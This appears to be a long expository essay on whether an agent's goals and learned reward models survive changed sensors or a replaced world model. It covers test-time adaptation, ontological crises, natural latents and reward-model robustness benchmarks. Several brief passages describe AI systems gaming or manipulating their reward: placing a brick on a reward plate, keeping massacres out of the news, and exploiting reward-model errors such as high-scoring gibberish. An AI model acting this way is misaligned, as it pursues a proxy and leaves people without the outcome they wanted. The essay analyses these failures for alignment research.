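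People who master a reversal may be building a new skill. *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control* describes people who tracked a moving target with a rotated or mirrored cursor. The rotation group compensated in both slow and fast movements and showed aftereffects of about 25 degrees, so they had at least partly adjusted their existing control of the hand. The mirror group compensated only in slow movements and showed no aftereffects, which suggests that they had learned a new way to control the hand.

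Like the blind users of Bach-y-Rita's device, these people did not need new values. They saw the target and their hand or cursor in the same display or through the same prism, so when they saw no error, they had still hit the target. Their way of learning from the error was outdated, so practice made them worse at first, but they could recover because the error they saw still measured the right thing. The corridor agent with the sensor reward also gets worse with practice at first, but its way of learning works and its standard is wrong, so it has no correct measure to guide a recovery.

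### Adapting without a reward

A robot in someone's home often has no reward to learn from, because the equipment that measured success stayed in the laboratory. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to repair a robot's perception without a reward. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) describes an early method in which the part of the network that processes camera images is also trained to help predict which action the robot took between one image and the next. The robot has a record of its actions to check these predictions against, so it can continue this training after the reward is gone.

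The adaptation improved performance in 31 of 36 test environments with changes such as new colours, textures and video backgrounds. For example, a simulated walker in randomly recoloured scenes scored 468 with the adaptation and 406 without it. The method also worked on a real robot arm under moving disco lights.

In the corridor, this training could correct for the crossed sensor, because the agent would learn that going right now leads to a "left end" reading. But reversed motors produce the same pattern, and the method would then wrongly adjust for a working sensor. If both the sensor and the motors were reversed, the agent's predictions would already be correct and nothing would change.

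Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, designed a network that tolerates shuffled inputs. Each input goes to a separate copy of the same small network, which also receives the agent's previous action. Each copy uses changes in its input over time to infer what kind of signal it is, and the system combines the copies' outputs in a way that doesn't depend on their order. When swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, this agent averaged 472 points with its five inputs in the usual order and 471 with them shuffled. An ordinary network averaged 593 in the usual order but 38 after shuffling.

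The agent needs some time to identify its inputs. When the researchers reshuffled them every 25 steps, its score dropped to 107. It also can't handle shuffled actions. According to Tang and Ha, an agent could learn what each action now does only from feedback that includes reward. The mirrored corridor shows why they are probably right, at least where the rest of the agent's experience fits more than one explanation.

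Zhou, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a reward helps a robot adapt to changed images. They trained a policy and a world model on clean images and then froze both. When the images change, a new network learns to translate them into images the world model would expect after the robot's actions. If rewards are available, the translated images must also lead the world model to predict those rewards correctly. The table gives average scores on five simulated tasks with distracting videos in the background, next to those of Hansen and colleagues' method.

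| Task | Translation with reward | Translation without reward | Guessing the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 809 | 215 | 130 |
| Swing up a pole | 773 | 145 | 123 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 948 | 769 | 96 |
| Stand | 953 | 328 | 336 |
| Walk | 722 | 129 | 108 |

Without the reward, the average falls from 841 to 317. One reason may be that the translation network loses small details that matter, such as the ball. Another is that several translations can fit the images equally well. Zhou and colleagues prove that if two distortions produce the same distribution of images for the same actions, no method that uses only images and actions can tell them apart. In the simplest case, with ten equally likely images and no role for time, the images can be exchanged in more than three million ways without changing the distribution. A reward that differs between the images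 can show which translation is correct.

That works only if the sensor change did not break the reward itself. In these simulations, the simulator computes the rewards without a camera, so visual distractions don't affect them. In the corridor with the crossed sensor, the plate reward would support the correct translation, in which "left end" now means the right end, but the sensor reward would count against it, because the agent would get 0 where it should get 1 according to the translated report.

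When there is no reward, an agent can instead adapt using its critic, the value function that many agents learn alongside their policy. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) freeze the critic after training and let a walking robot adjust its policy towards actions with high predicted value. Because a critic can be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions, their method favours actions for which the critic's predictions are more spread out, and it trains mostly on situations where the predicted value is low. They report improvements of up to 80 per cent in the abstract and up to 50 per cent in the introduction. The method also helped a real four-legged robot with a weight of 2 or 3 kilograms strapped to one calf.

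The tested changes were heavier loads, rough ground and slippery ground. These alter how the robot should move, but a joint sensor still measures the angle of the same joint. The critic reads the same observations as the policy, so swapping the sensor wires would cause errors in both. In the corridor, a critic trained before the swap would still rate the report "right end" highly, so an agent that followed it after the swap would move to cell 1 and stay there. Rohde and Di Paolo's light seeker failed in a similar way, by following a signal that worked like a forecast.

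*Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a direct test of a fixed reward under changed perception. The experiment kept the reward the same, changed the observations completely, and trained policies that read only recent rewards and actions. A driving policy of this kind keeps going while the reward is high and steers differently when it drops. In the corridor, such an agent could press "right" three times and, if the plate gave no reward, press "left" instead. It would reach cell 4 even with both the sensor and the motors mirrored.

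Swapping all the colours made little difference to these policies' average scores, which went from 97.1 to 96.0 when steering a point to a target and from 759 to 755 when balancing a pole. In a car-racing game the average fell from 775 to 716, but scores varied so much between runs that the drop may be chance. The scores could hardly have changed much, because the policies don't receive the colours as input. The more informative result is that the reward contained enough information to act on. The policies achieved between 66 and 95 per cent of the performance of policies that read the full state. One policy trained on a flat, top-down racing game could drive in a three-dimensional version and steer a simulated robot through scans of real buildings without further training. It could also be used to train an ordinary camera-based policy to drive in the three-dimensional game within 70,000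 steps.

This requires a reward that changes with nearly every move, and it gets harder as the task gains dimensions. When the point moved in one dimension, the policy earned 99 per cent of the maximum reward, but in six dimensions it earned only 57 per cent. Byrd and colleagues also estimated the reward from camera images after training on 100,000 examples. The pole-balancing policy scored 736 with the estimated reward and 836 with the true reward. A policy that had to estimate the full state from the same number of images scored 189, no better than random actions.

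All of these tests took place in simulation. On a real robot, the driving reward would depend on the robot's position relative to its route, which Byrd and colleagues assume a localization system can supply. If that system uses the same camera as the agent, replacing the camera may change the reward as well as the observations.

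## What becomes of a goal when the agent's model of the world is replaced?

The corridor agent with crossed sensor wires had a correct model of the corridor, but an agent may also discover that its model is wrong. If its goal refers to things in the old model that the new one doesn't contain, the goal no longer determines what the agent should do. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

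De Blanc's example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, the movement of atoms determines the temperature, so its designers can define the goal as a utility function that scores each state of the model by how the atoms move. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its new model may not include atoms at all, in which case the utility function cannot score the new model's states.

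Designers could prevent this by never letting the agent change its model, but de Blanc thinks such an agent would not be very powerful. They could also wait and write the goal in terms of whatever model the agent eventually learns, but they might not understand that model. De Blanc therefore wants designers to write the goal for a simple model they understand and give the agent a procedure for carrying the goal over to better models.

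### Translating the goal

The procedure leaves the old utility function as it is and translates states of the new model into states of the old one. If $U_0$ is the old utility function, the score of a new state $s$ is

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_0(s')$$

where $\phi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability with which $s$ translates into the old state $s'$. The map $\phi$ uses probabilities because a new state may have no single counterpart. A new state that translates with probability 0.7 into an old state worth 1, and otherwise into one worth 0, gets a score of 0.7.

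De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. When the agent takes an action $x$, the model moves to another state with the probabilities listed in a table $T^x$. It then produces a sensor reading with the probabilities listed in a table $A$. Two good models of the same world should behave alike, so the procedure looks for the translation under which they behave most alike:

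1. Pick a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones and a map $\psi$ from old states to new ones.
2. Translate a new state into the old model with $\phi$, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the result back with $\psi$. Compare this with the new model's own prediction.
3. Compare the sensor readings that the old model predicts for the translated state with those that the new model predicts.
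4. Make the same comparisons in the other direction, with the new model standing in for the old one.
5. Add up the errors for all states and actions, and adjust both maps to make the total as small as possible.

De Blanc measures each error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities $Q$ approximates another set $P$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

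If a model is certain of an outcome and the translated prediction gives it a probability of one half, the error is 1 bit. If the translated prediction rules the outcome out, the error is infinite. With subscripts 0 and 1 for the old and new models, the total is

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in front of the translated readings. That doesn't fit the paper's own description, and it would treat sensor readings as if they were states.)

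### A corridor with a fifth cell

De Blanc tried the procedure on the four-cell corridor, with the same three sensor readings and the goal of standing at the right end. The agent then learned that the corridor had five cells. De Blanc thinks it should still go to the right end. One could make a weak case for stopping one cell short, since the corridor is longer than expected, but anything else would be strange.

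A simple program started from random maps and kept making small improvements. It got stuck at several solutions, and the table shows the best of ten runs.

| New cell | Sensor reading | Translates into | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left end | Old cell 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Middle | Old cell 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Middle | Old cell 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | Middle | Old cell 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Right end | Old cell 4 | 1 |

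The translated goal is at the right end because of the sensor readings. New cell 5 always produces "right end", and in the old model only cell 4 does that. If $\phi$ translated new cell 5 into old cell 3, the old model would rule out the reading the agent actually gets, and the error would be infinite.

The three middle cells produce the same reading, so only the results of moving can distinguish them, and no map fits those results perfectly. For example, a move to the right from new cell 2 leads to new cell 3. The old model predicts a move from old cell 2 to old cell 3. Old cell 3 translates back into new cell 4 with a probability of about 0.72 and into new cell 3 with a probability of 0.28, which gives an error of about 1.8 bits.

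The errors in the middle don't affect this goal, but they would affect others. If the designers had wanted the agent to stand in old cell 3, the same map would give new cell 4 a score of 1 and new cell 3 a score of about 0.5. In the old corridor, "next to the right end" and "two steps from the left end" were the same place, so the designers never had to decide which they meant. The procedure gives the higher score to the cell next to the right end, for reasons unrelated to why the designers wanted the agent there.

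De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and he hoped mainly to get others to work on the problem. In an online discussion of the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it premature to look for algorithms while so many philosophical questions were open. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes if its two distributions are swapped. De Blanc doesn't explain the choice, but the asymmetry is fairly harmless here because the procedure compares the models in both directions, so the total is the same whichever model counts as the old one.

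I think the more serious problem is that the map depends only on predictions. Suppose a robot vacuum's old model has two kinds of mess that look the same and respond to suction in the same way, but the owner minds only one of them. Swapping them would not raise the error, even though the goal depends on which is which.

### Why the sensors have to stay the same

De Blanc treats the agent's possible readings and actions as fixed properties of its body, and lists the replacement of sensors or motors among the problems still to solve. The method depends on this assumption because it uses the readings to relate the new model to the old. If a new camera delivers different kinds of reading, the tables $A_0$ and $A_1$ have different rows and cannot be compared. If a technician merely crosses the wires, the tables have the same rows, but any map that pairs each cell with a single other cell gives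 an infinite error. An ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense is therefore different from the change in perception that worries critics of built-in values, even if a new instrument often leads someone to a new theory.

Defining the goal in terms of the readings would avoid the crisis, since the set of possible readings stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter, works this way and maximises the numbers that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc rejects the idea because people who build an agent want it to change its surroundings. Any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal.

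In the corridor, the sensor reward still works without translation when there is a fifth cell, although crossed wires broke it. The model reward could recover from crossed wires but needs a translation when the cells change. The pressure plate under the last cell works in both cases, but De Blanc's objection still applies to it, because an agent that could carry a brick might put it on the plate and leave.

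### An agent that never gives up its ontology

An early reply to de Blanc was that an agent faces this crisis only if someone builds it to switch ontologies. An agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to possibilities before it has any evidence. If the designers write the prior and the utility function in the same terms, evidence can only shift probability among possibilities that the agent could describe from the beginning. The agent may become more and more confused, or may describe the new facts clumsily in the old terms, but its utility function always applies.

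Suppose the corridor agent can only model the corridor as four cells but allows that its wheels sometimes slip. It needs four moves to get from the left end of the real corridor to the right end, instead of the three it expected, so it will conclude that about one move in four fails. At that rate, only about a third of its trips should take exactly four moves, but all of them do, so its model predicts badly. Its goal is still to be in cell 4, though, and its model still places it there when the sensor reads "right end", and it still goes to the correct place.

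The physics agent might do worse. If its prior allows any arrangement of classical atoms, it could explain quantum measurements by supposing that a hidden machine made of ordinary atoms calculates the results and feeds them to the agent's instruments. The agent's utility function would still have a definite value, but the function might now refer to the temperature of a region inside this imaginary machine.

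The critic concedes this, but says that a utility function written by people may then no longer correspond to reality in the way they intended. The reply is right that the goal remains defined, but the designers may be no better off. They would see a formula stop working if it had no inputs, but they may not notice if an agent with a clumsy model is pursuing the wrong thing.

The critic also doubts that designers will ever write a prior and a utility function in the same terms. Today's agents mostly learn their models from data, which makes it harder to state a goal in terms of the model.

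### Pointing to a concept that doesn't exist yet

Suppose a designer wants an AI to value trees and expects it to learn a concept of a tree much like our own. The designer would like to write a function that finds this concept in the trained network and counts the trees the AI believes exist. But nobody can write this function before training, because nobody knows which parts of the network will hold the concept or how they will encode it. Hibbard's designers faced the same difficulty because they had to describe what they wanted before the agent had a model.

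Some alignment researchers argue that evolution also faced the problem of tying goals to a learned model of the world. A genome cannot specify a link between the idea of death and fear, because the idea forms through learning, and in different brain cells in different people. Even a rough location might not help. People who are blind from birth use parts of their brains quite differently from sighted people, so a circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person could miss it.

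A genome can, however, connect a circuit to the eye or the tongue, because their nerves grow in predictable places. On this view, evolution built in rewards that depend on the senses and the state of the body, and people learn most of their values from those rewards.

The argument also applies to changes of ontology. A genome cannot contain a routine that detects when someone learns that animals are made of cells and then preserves that person's love for their dog. Yet people who learn this still love their dogs. One suggestion is that they keep their old model, adding cells to what they know about dogs while mostly still thinking of the dog as a dog. A robot vacuum could likewise keep its grid of clean and dirty squares alongside a new model of drifting particles, as long as something kept the two consistent.

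Critics from behaviour genetics object that genes seem to influence values far more than this allows. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Twin studies put it at about half for human traits on average, and at about 40 per cent for political values. For intelligence it rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood, though one might expect genes to matter less as people learn more. The critics also point out that a genome builds hearts and eyes without access to a finished one.

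These figures show that genes matter but not how they act. Someone born with an unusual sense of taste will end up liking unusual dishes, although no gene refers to those dishes. Inborn rewards can also take time to take full effect. A child with a temperament suited to strict authority may not meet an argument for it until adulthood, and then find it convincing, so we would expect heritability to rise with age. The comparison with hearts also fails, because a heart grows in much the same place in everyone, while the location of a concept depends on what a person has learned.

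A better objection is that a genome may not need to find the concept. A newly hatched chick follows whatever large thing moves nearby, which is nearly always its mother, and soon learns to recognise her in detail. A crude detector has attached the chick to something its genome could not have encoded. Fear and hunger may work in a similar way. Older parts of the nervous system regulated these states long before the cortex evolved, and if the cortex forms its concepts partly to predict them, a concept such as "dangerous stranger" is connected to fear from the start. Researchers still dispute how much of human value arises this way.

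Both mechanisms rely on signals from the senses or the body, so they are compatible with the original argument. They suggest that a designer could use a simple signal early in training to attach an agent to a concept that nobody can yet locate. But the agent will value whatever set off the signal at the time, just as chicks that first see a person or a glider will follow that instead of their mother.

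### Values that refer to things in someone's model

Unlike de Blanc's agent, which has to translate its own old goal, an AI meant to serve people has to translate their goals. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are much like the goal about atoms. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are latent variables, meaning that people use a model of the world to infer them from what they observe. Someone who wants a stranger to be happy would not be satisfied if the stranger only looked happy.

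Wentworth's hardest example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, an AI that tries to help has two bad options. It can adopt the person's model of the world and make false predictions, or it can use a better model, in which what the person cares about may not be defined.

Asking people what they want does not solve this. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but fails to notice a massacre the pictures don't show. The AI may then learn to keep massacres out of the news. Watching what people do also has limits, because someone may care about people their choices will never affect.

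Some latent variables clearly correspond to something outside the model. An observer who looks closely at one tree learns a lot about other trees, and an alien with very different concepts could discover and use the same regularity. Wentworth wanted a way to tell when a variable in one mind has a counterpart in the world or in another mind, and what that counterpart is.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a partial answer in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with completely different latent variables. For Alice to be sure that her latent variable $\Lambda$ has a counterpart in Bob's model, $\Lambda$ must meet two conditions.

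Mediation requires that $\Lambda$ account for everything that the two observables have in common. Once Alice knows $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells her nothing more about $X_2$:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Redundancy requires that either observable be enough by itself to determine $\Lambda$, so that there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

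A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose $X_1$ is a record of 500 rolls of a loaded die and $X_2$ is a record of the next 500. The die's bias satisfies mediation, because someone who knows it learns nothing about the later rolls from the earlier ones. It also nearly satisfies redundancy, because either record is enough to estimate it well. The result of the first roll is not redundant, because it can't be determined from the second record.

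The theorem assumes that Bob's latent variable also satisfies mediation, meaning that it fully explains the connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Under this assumption, Bob's variable always determines Alice's if hers is natural, and this is guaranteed only for natural latents.

The first half has a short proof in the exact case. Given any value of Bob's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But these are also always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So each value of Bob's variable determines the value of Alice's. For the other half, Bob can use $X_1$ as his latent variable, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $X_1$ is known. He could also use $X_2$. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

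*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes a case in which Alice thinks of a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and Bob is a large neural network that has learned to predict the same numbers. If a researcher finds a pattern of activity in the network that accounts for the connection between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, that pattern must contain the die's bias, however strange the rest of the network looks. It may also contain other information. If the pattern, like the bias, is a natural latent, each determines the other.

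The theorem's conditions rarely hold exactly, but it tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches. Someone who has seen only one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

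Another example is the temperature of a gas. Measurements in any one part of the container are enough to estimate it, and once it is known, the details of one part give practically no information about the details of another. De Blanc's agent also had a goal about temperature, and the theorem suggests that this goal could survive the move to quantum physics. The designers would have to define temperature as whatever instrument readings in different parts of the room have in common, and both models would have to predict those readings equally well. If they defined it by the movement of atoms, the theorem wouldn't apply, because the new model has no such atoms to observe.

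### What the theorem leaves open about values

Alice's guarantee requires her and Bob to agree about $X_1$ and $X_2$, but not about anything else. This makes the theorem more useful for an agent that replaces its model, since a better model usually changes some predictions and keeps others. But the two models must share some observables, so the theorem, like de Blanc's method, does not help an agent whose only sensor has been replaced by one with unfamiliar readings.

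A natural latent also may not exist. In the exact case, one exists only if some quantity can be read from each observable and the observables are independent given that quantity. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Wentworth and Lorell expect everyday concepts such as cars and trees to need more complicated structures with several latent variables. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, criticizes the literature for having too few worked examples and connecting its mathematics only loosely to real concepts.

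There has been some progress on a looser kind of natural latent, which is easier to look for in data and requires only that each of the three variables account for the connection between the other two. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever an approximate natural latent of this kind exists, so does one that approximately satisfies the stricter conditions. The online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in that proof, but a new proof followed in August 2026.

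Even when a counterpart exists, someone still has to find it, because the theorem shows that a function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists but does not give the function. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of his research, adds that natural latents reveal much about what information a good model must carry but much less about the form that information will take. An engineer needs to know that form to connect a reward to the concept of a clean floor.

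A reader of *The Plan* raised a different objection. Any mind that studies gases may need the concept of temperature, but concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, and an AI with another design may have no natural use for them. If so, translation is less reliable for much of what people care about than for physical quantities. The theorem doesn't settle this, because Bob's variable has to determine Alice's only if his model explains the same observations as hers. An AI that predicts human behaviour very well might need some counterpart of love, but it would not have to care about love.

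Wentworth's ghost example shows how a correct translation of a goal can still fail to capture what a person cares about. Suppose Alice believes that unhappy ghosts make her house creak, and she can tell their mood equally well from the noises in the attic or the cellar. Bob knows that the wind causes the creaking. If the noises in the two places have nothing else in common, the ghosts' mood is a natural latent in Alice's model, and the wind in Bob's model determines it. "The ghosts are happy" then translates into "the air is still". An AI that used this translation to keep the ghosts happy would shelter the house from the wind. Once Alice understood what it had done, she might reasonably say that she had never cared about the wind.

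## Do reward models learned from data survive a change in perception?

An engineer who cannot define a clean floor in terms of the robot's model of the world can train a reward model on examples instead. The reward model takes camera images or text as input, and enough varied examples might teach it to ignore differences that don't matter, such as a new camera angle or different wording. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that current reward models handle some of these differences but fail on others. They can also make serious errors when the sensors have not changed.

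### How engineers train a reward model

When the data are comparisons, training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model's scores for two clips $A$ and $B$ add up to $\hat R(A)$ and $\hat R(B)$, the formula predicts that a person will prefer $A$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}}$$

If the reward model gives a total reward of 2 to a clip of a robot vacuum cleaning under the sofa and 1 to a clip of it circling a chair, it predicts a 73 per cent chance that a person will prefer the sofa clip. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For chatbots, people compare two answers to the same question instead of two clips.

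Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, to directly score videos of a robot's attempts at a task from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most of the public videos they started from show successes, so they created failures by pairing some of the same videos with instructions the robot had not followed. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short to create half-finished attempts. Without these additions, the average error of the smaller of their two models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

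*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that combines scores and comparisons. Its training data include more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The model learns to estimate progress from successful demonstrations, on the assumption that a robot a third of the way through the video has done a third of the task. It also learns to judge which of two videos follows the instruction better and to predict whether the task is complete. The researchers played parts of successful videos backwards to give the model examples of lost progress.

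After this training, engineers usually freeze the reward model and train a policy on its scores. The frozen model can work with a new camera only if its training data prepared it for the change. Lee and colleagues used a frozen reward model to train a real robot arm to move a toy monkey onto a towel. The arm succeeded in 5 per cent of trials before training and 50 per cent afterwards, while an arm trained on a person's judgements reached 75 per cent.

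### The same events through another camera

The most direct test is to change the camera view while keeping the events the same. In an example from *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026), zooming the camera changed the average score of one simulated recording by 314 per cent under the reward model VIPER, 34 per cent under Diffusion Reward, 42 per cent under ReWiND and 1.4 per cent under the paper's own model, DiTaR. VIPER's scores went down over much of the recording and Diffusion Reward's went up. ReWiND's scores still rose as the robot progressed, but even a uniform shift can change what an agent learns if the task can end early, as in the EarlyTerm environments.

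Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, measured errors instead of shifts. They fine-tuned Robometer separately for four simulated tasks, using a wide range of camera angles, then tested it at angles within that range and far outside it. The table gives the average error in estimated progress, as a percentage of the whole task.

| Task | Original, familiar angles | Original, far angles | Fine-tuned, familiar angles | Fine-tuned, far angles |
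|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 20 | 19 | 11 | 10 |
| Push a cube | 24 | 26 | 7 | 16 |
| Stack cubes | 28 | 29 | 14 | 14 |
| Insert a peg | 16 | 15 | 6 | 11 |

Camera angle hardly affects the original Robometer, but its estimates are poor from every angle. Fine-tuning makes it much more accurate, but on two of the tasks, about half of that improvement or more disappears at unfamiliar angles. An engineer who tested the fine-tuned model only with the cameras used in training would miss this loss.

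Tu and colleagues reduced the error to between 3 and 5 per cent at all these angles by giving the model each camera's position and having it combine two views. However, the second camera never moved, so one of the model's two views was always unchanged.

Sometimes the camera does not show the outcome, for instance because the robot's arm blocks the view. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 reward models on recordings of real robots, some filmed from angles that hid the evidence needed to judge the outcome. None of the models signalled that this evidence was missing. A robot trained with such a model can receive a high reward for an outcome the camera did not capture.

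A high correlation between progress estimates and elapsed time doesn't show that a reward model works in unfamiliar settings. Robometer's estimates have a correlation of 0.94 with elapsed time in successful videos from unfamiliar places, cameras and robots, about the same as in familiar ones. But Liang, Lin and colleagues point out in their November survey that any score that simply rises with time would pass this test. The original Robometer's large errors in the table are compatible with such a correlation, because a model can put the frames in the right order and still misjudge how much of the task is done.

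The benchmark that accompanies RoboReward tests how well models mark whole attempts, including failed ones. It contains 2,831 videos of 14 types of robot, and people checked the reference mark for every video. The best of 22 models, the larger version of RoboReward, was off by 0.67 marks on average, but by 1.39 on videos of one two-armed robot. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, was off by 0.81 on average, with averages ranging from 0.28 on one collection of videos to 1.37 on another. The collections differ in robots, tasks and rooms as well as cameras, so the benchmark cannot show how much of this variation comes from viewpoint. It does show that a model's overall average error is a poor guide to how well it will judge a particular robot in a particular room.

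### Scoring positions instead of pictures

The corridor agent's plate reward survived crossed sensor wires because nobody computed it from the sensor. A reward model for a household robot usually has only a camera to work with, but engineers can choose what to extract from the picture before they score it. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, present a system called FLORA that does this from only five demonstrations of a task:

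1. It finds the gripper, the object and the target in the first image of a new attempt by matching them to a reference image.
2. It tracks points on them in three dimensions.
3. It expresses the positions of these points relative to the objects, so that the location of the camera should no longer matter.
4. A short program, which a language model wrote and an optimiser tuned in advance, turns the positions into a measure of progress.

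FLORA then uses this measure for potential-based shaping, so it gives the robot hints without changing which policy is best.

In eight simulated tasks, the researchers mixed successful, partly successful and random attempts and compared each reward model's ranking of them with the simulator's ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers also trained two earlier reward models, ReWiND and LIV, on demonstrations of each task.

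| Test condition | FLORA | ReWiND | LIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Objects and gripper moved by 40 cm | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Camera rotated by 30 degrees | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Objects of another colour and size | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

FLORA ranked the attempts best in every condition, but its rankings also worsened more than the other two's each time something changed. Of these changes, rotating the camera affected it least, as expected of a method designed to remove the camera's position from the calculation.

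Xu and colleagues then reused the same reward on a real robot arm that had to open a box. After each change to the set-up, they trained a policy for 30 minutes and tested it 20 times. When they turned the camera by almost 45 degrees, the robot succeeded 15 times with FLORA's reward and twice with ReWiND's. When they moved the box by about 10 centimetres, it succeeded 19 times with FLORA's reward and never with ReWiND's. With two unfamiliar boxes, it succeeded 18 and 17 times with FLORA's reward and again never with ReWiND's. In the original set-up, the robot had succeeded 8 times with ReWiND's reward after 20 minutes of training and 20 times after 40. ReWiND's reward could therefore train the robot to do the task, and its failures elsewhere are largely due to the changed conditions.

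These results are the best evidence so far that a frozen learned reward can survive a change of viewpoint, but the gripper and the objects always remained visible in the simulated tests, so the tests don't show what happens when the tracker loses them. FLORA also learns only the hints. In the real-robot experiments, the reward for success comes from a separate classifier that detects whether the box is open, and a new camera angle could still cause that classifier to make errors.

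A further experiment suggests that a reward model needs more than robustness to new positions. Xu and colleagues replaced FLORA's short program with a neural network that received the same tracked points. When the objects moved, the network's scores followed the course of successful attempts more closely than the program's did, with a correlation of 0.96 against 0.85. But the network agreed less with the simulator's ranking. In the original conditions, replacing the program with the network lowered that agreement from 0.80 to 0.60. The network had been trained only on successes and had mostly learned to raise its scores over time.

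### The same answer in other words

The same content can reach a chatbot's reward model as different text. A user may dictate a question instead of typing it, or a scanner may confuse similar-looking letters. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on inputs altered in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typing errors and text that software had read aloud and then transcribed. Each test item had a better and a worse answer. Nearly all the alterations should not change which answer is better, so a reliable reward model should prefer the same one as before.

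All ten models became less accurate, and on some alterations they did worse than guessing. In the original benchmark's mathematics problems, every correct solution put its result in a box and every wrong one put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95 per cent to as little as 73 per cent, because the models had been rewarding solutions partly for the box.

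Some of the other alterations are contrived, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of a correct computer program. Paraphrases are a fairer guide to ordinary use. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model in the standard way, and paraphrasing alone lowered its accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the subject. All the alterations together lowered its accuracy from 94 to 78 per cent on ordinary conversation and from 87 to 66 per cent on reasoning, where guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

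They then trained another model to give similar scores to an answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$. If $x$ is the question and $s$ is the score that people gave the answer, training minimises the average of

$$\big(\hat r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The first term is the usual error, and the second penalises the model for treating the two wordings differently. A larger $\alpha$ gives this penalty more weight. On conversation, the loss of accuracy shrank from 15 to 8 percentage points, and the model became more robust to changes it had not trained on, such as typing errors. However, its accuracy on the original wording fell from 94 to 91 per cent. On reasoning, the loss of accuracy shrank only from 21 to 16 points. A designer can thus teach a reward model to ignore a difference by supplying examples of it, and some of this robustness carries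 over to other differences, but far from all of it.

Reward models that score each step of an argument have a similar weakness. *EST-PRM* (2026) reports that padding an argument with redundant restatements changes the scores even though the final answer stays the same. Weaknesses like these become more serious when someone looks for them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts with pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly and searches for rewordings that preserve the meaning but reverse the ranking. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that the top model on a standard benchmark can score meaningless text above GPT-5's answers. Users are unlikely to type such text by accident, but an agent that trains on a reward model also searches for whatever scores highly, and it may find mistakes that an ordinary test would miss.

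### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

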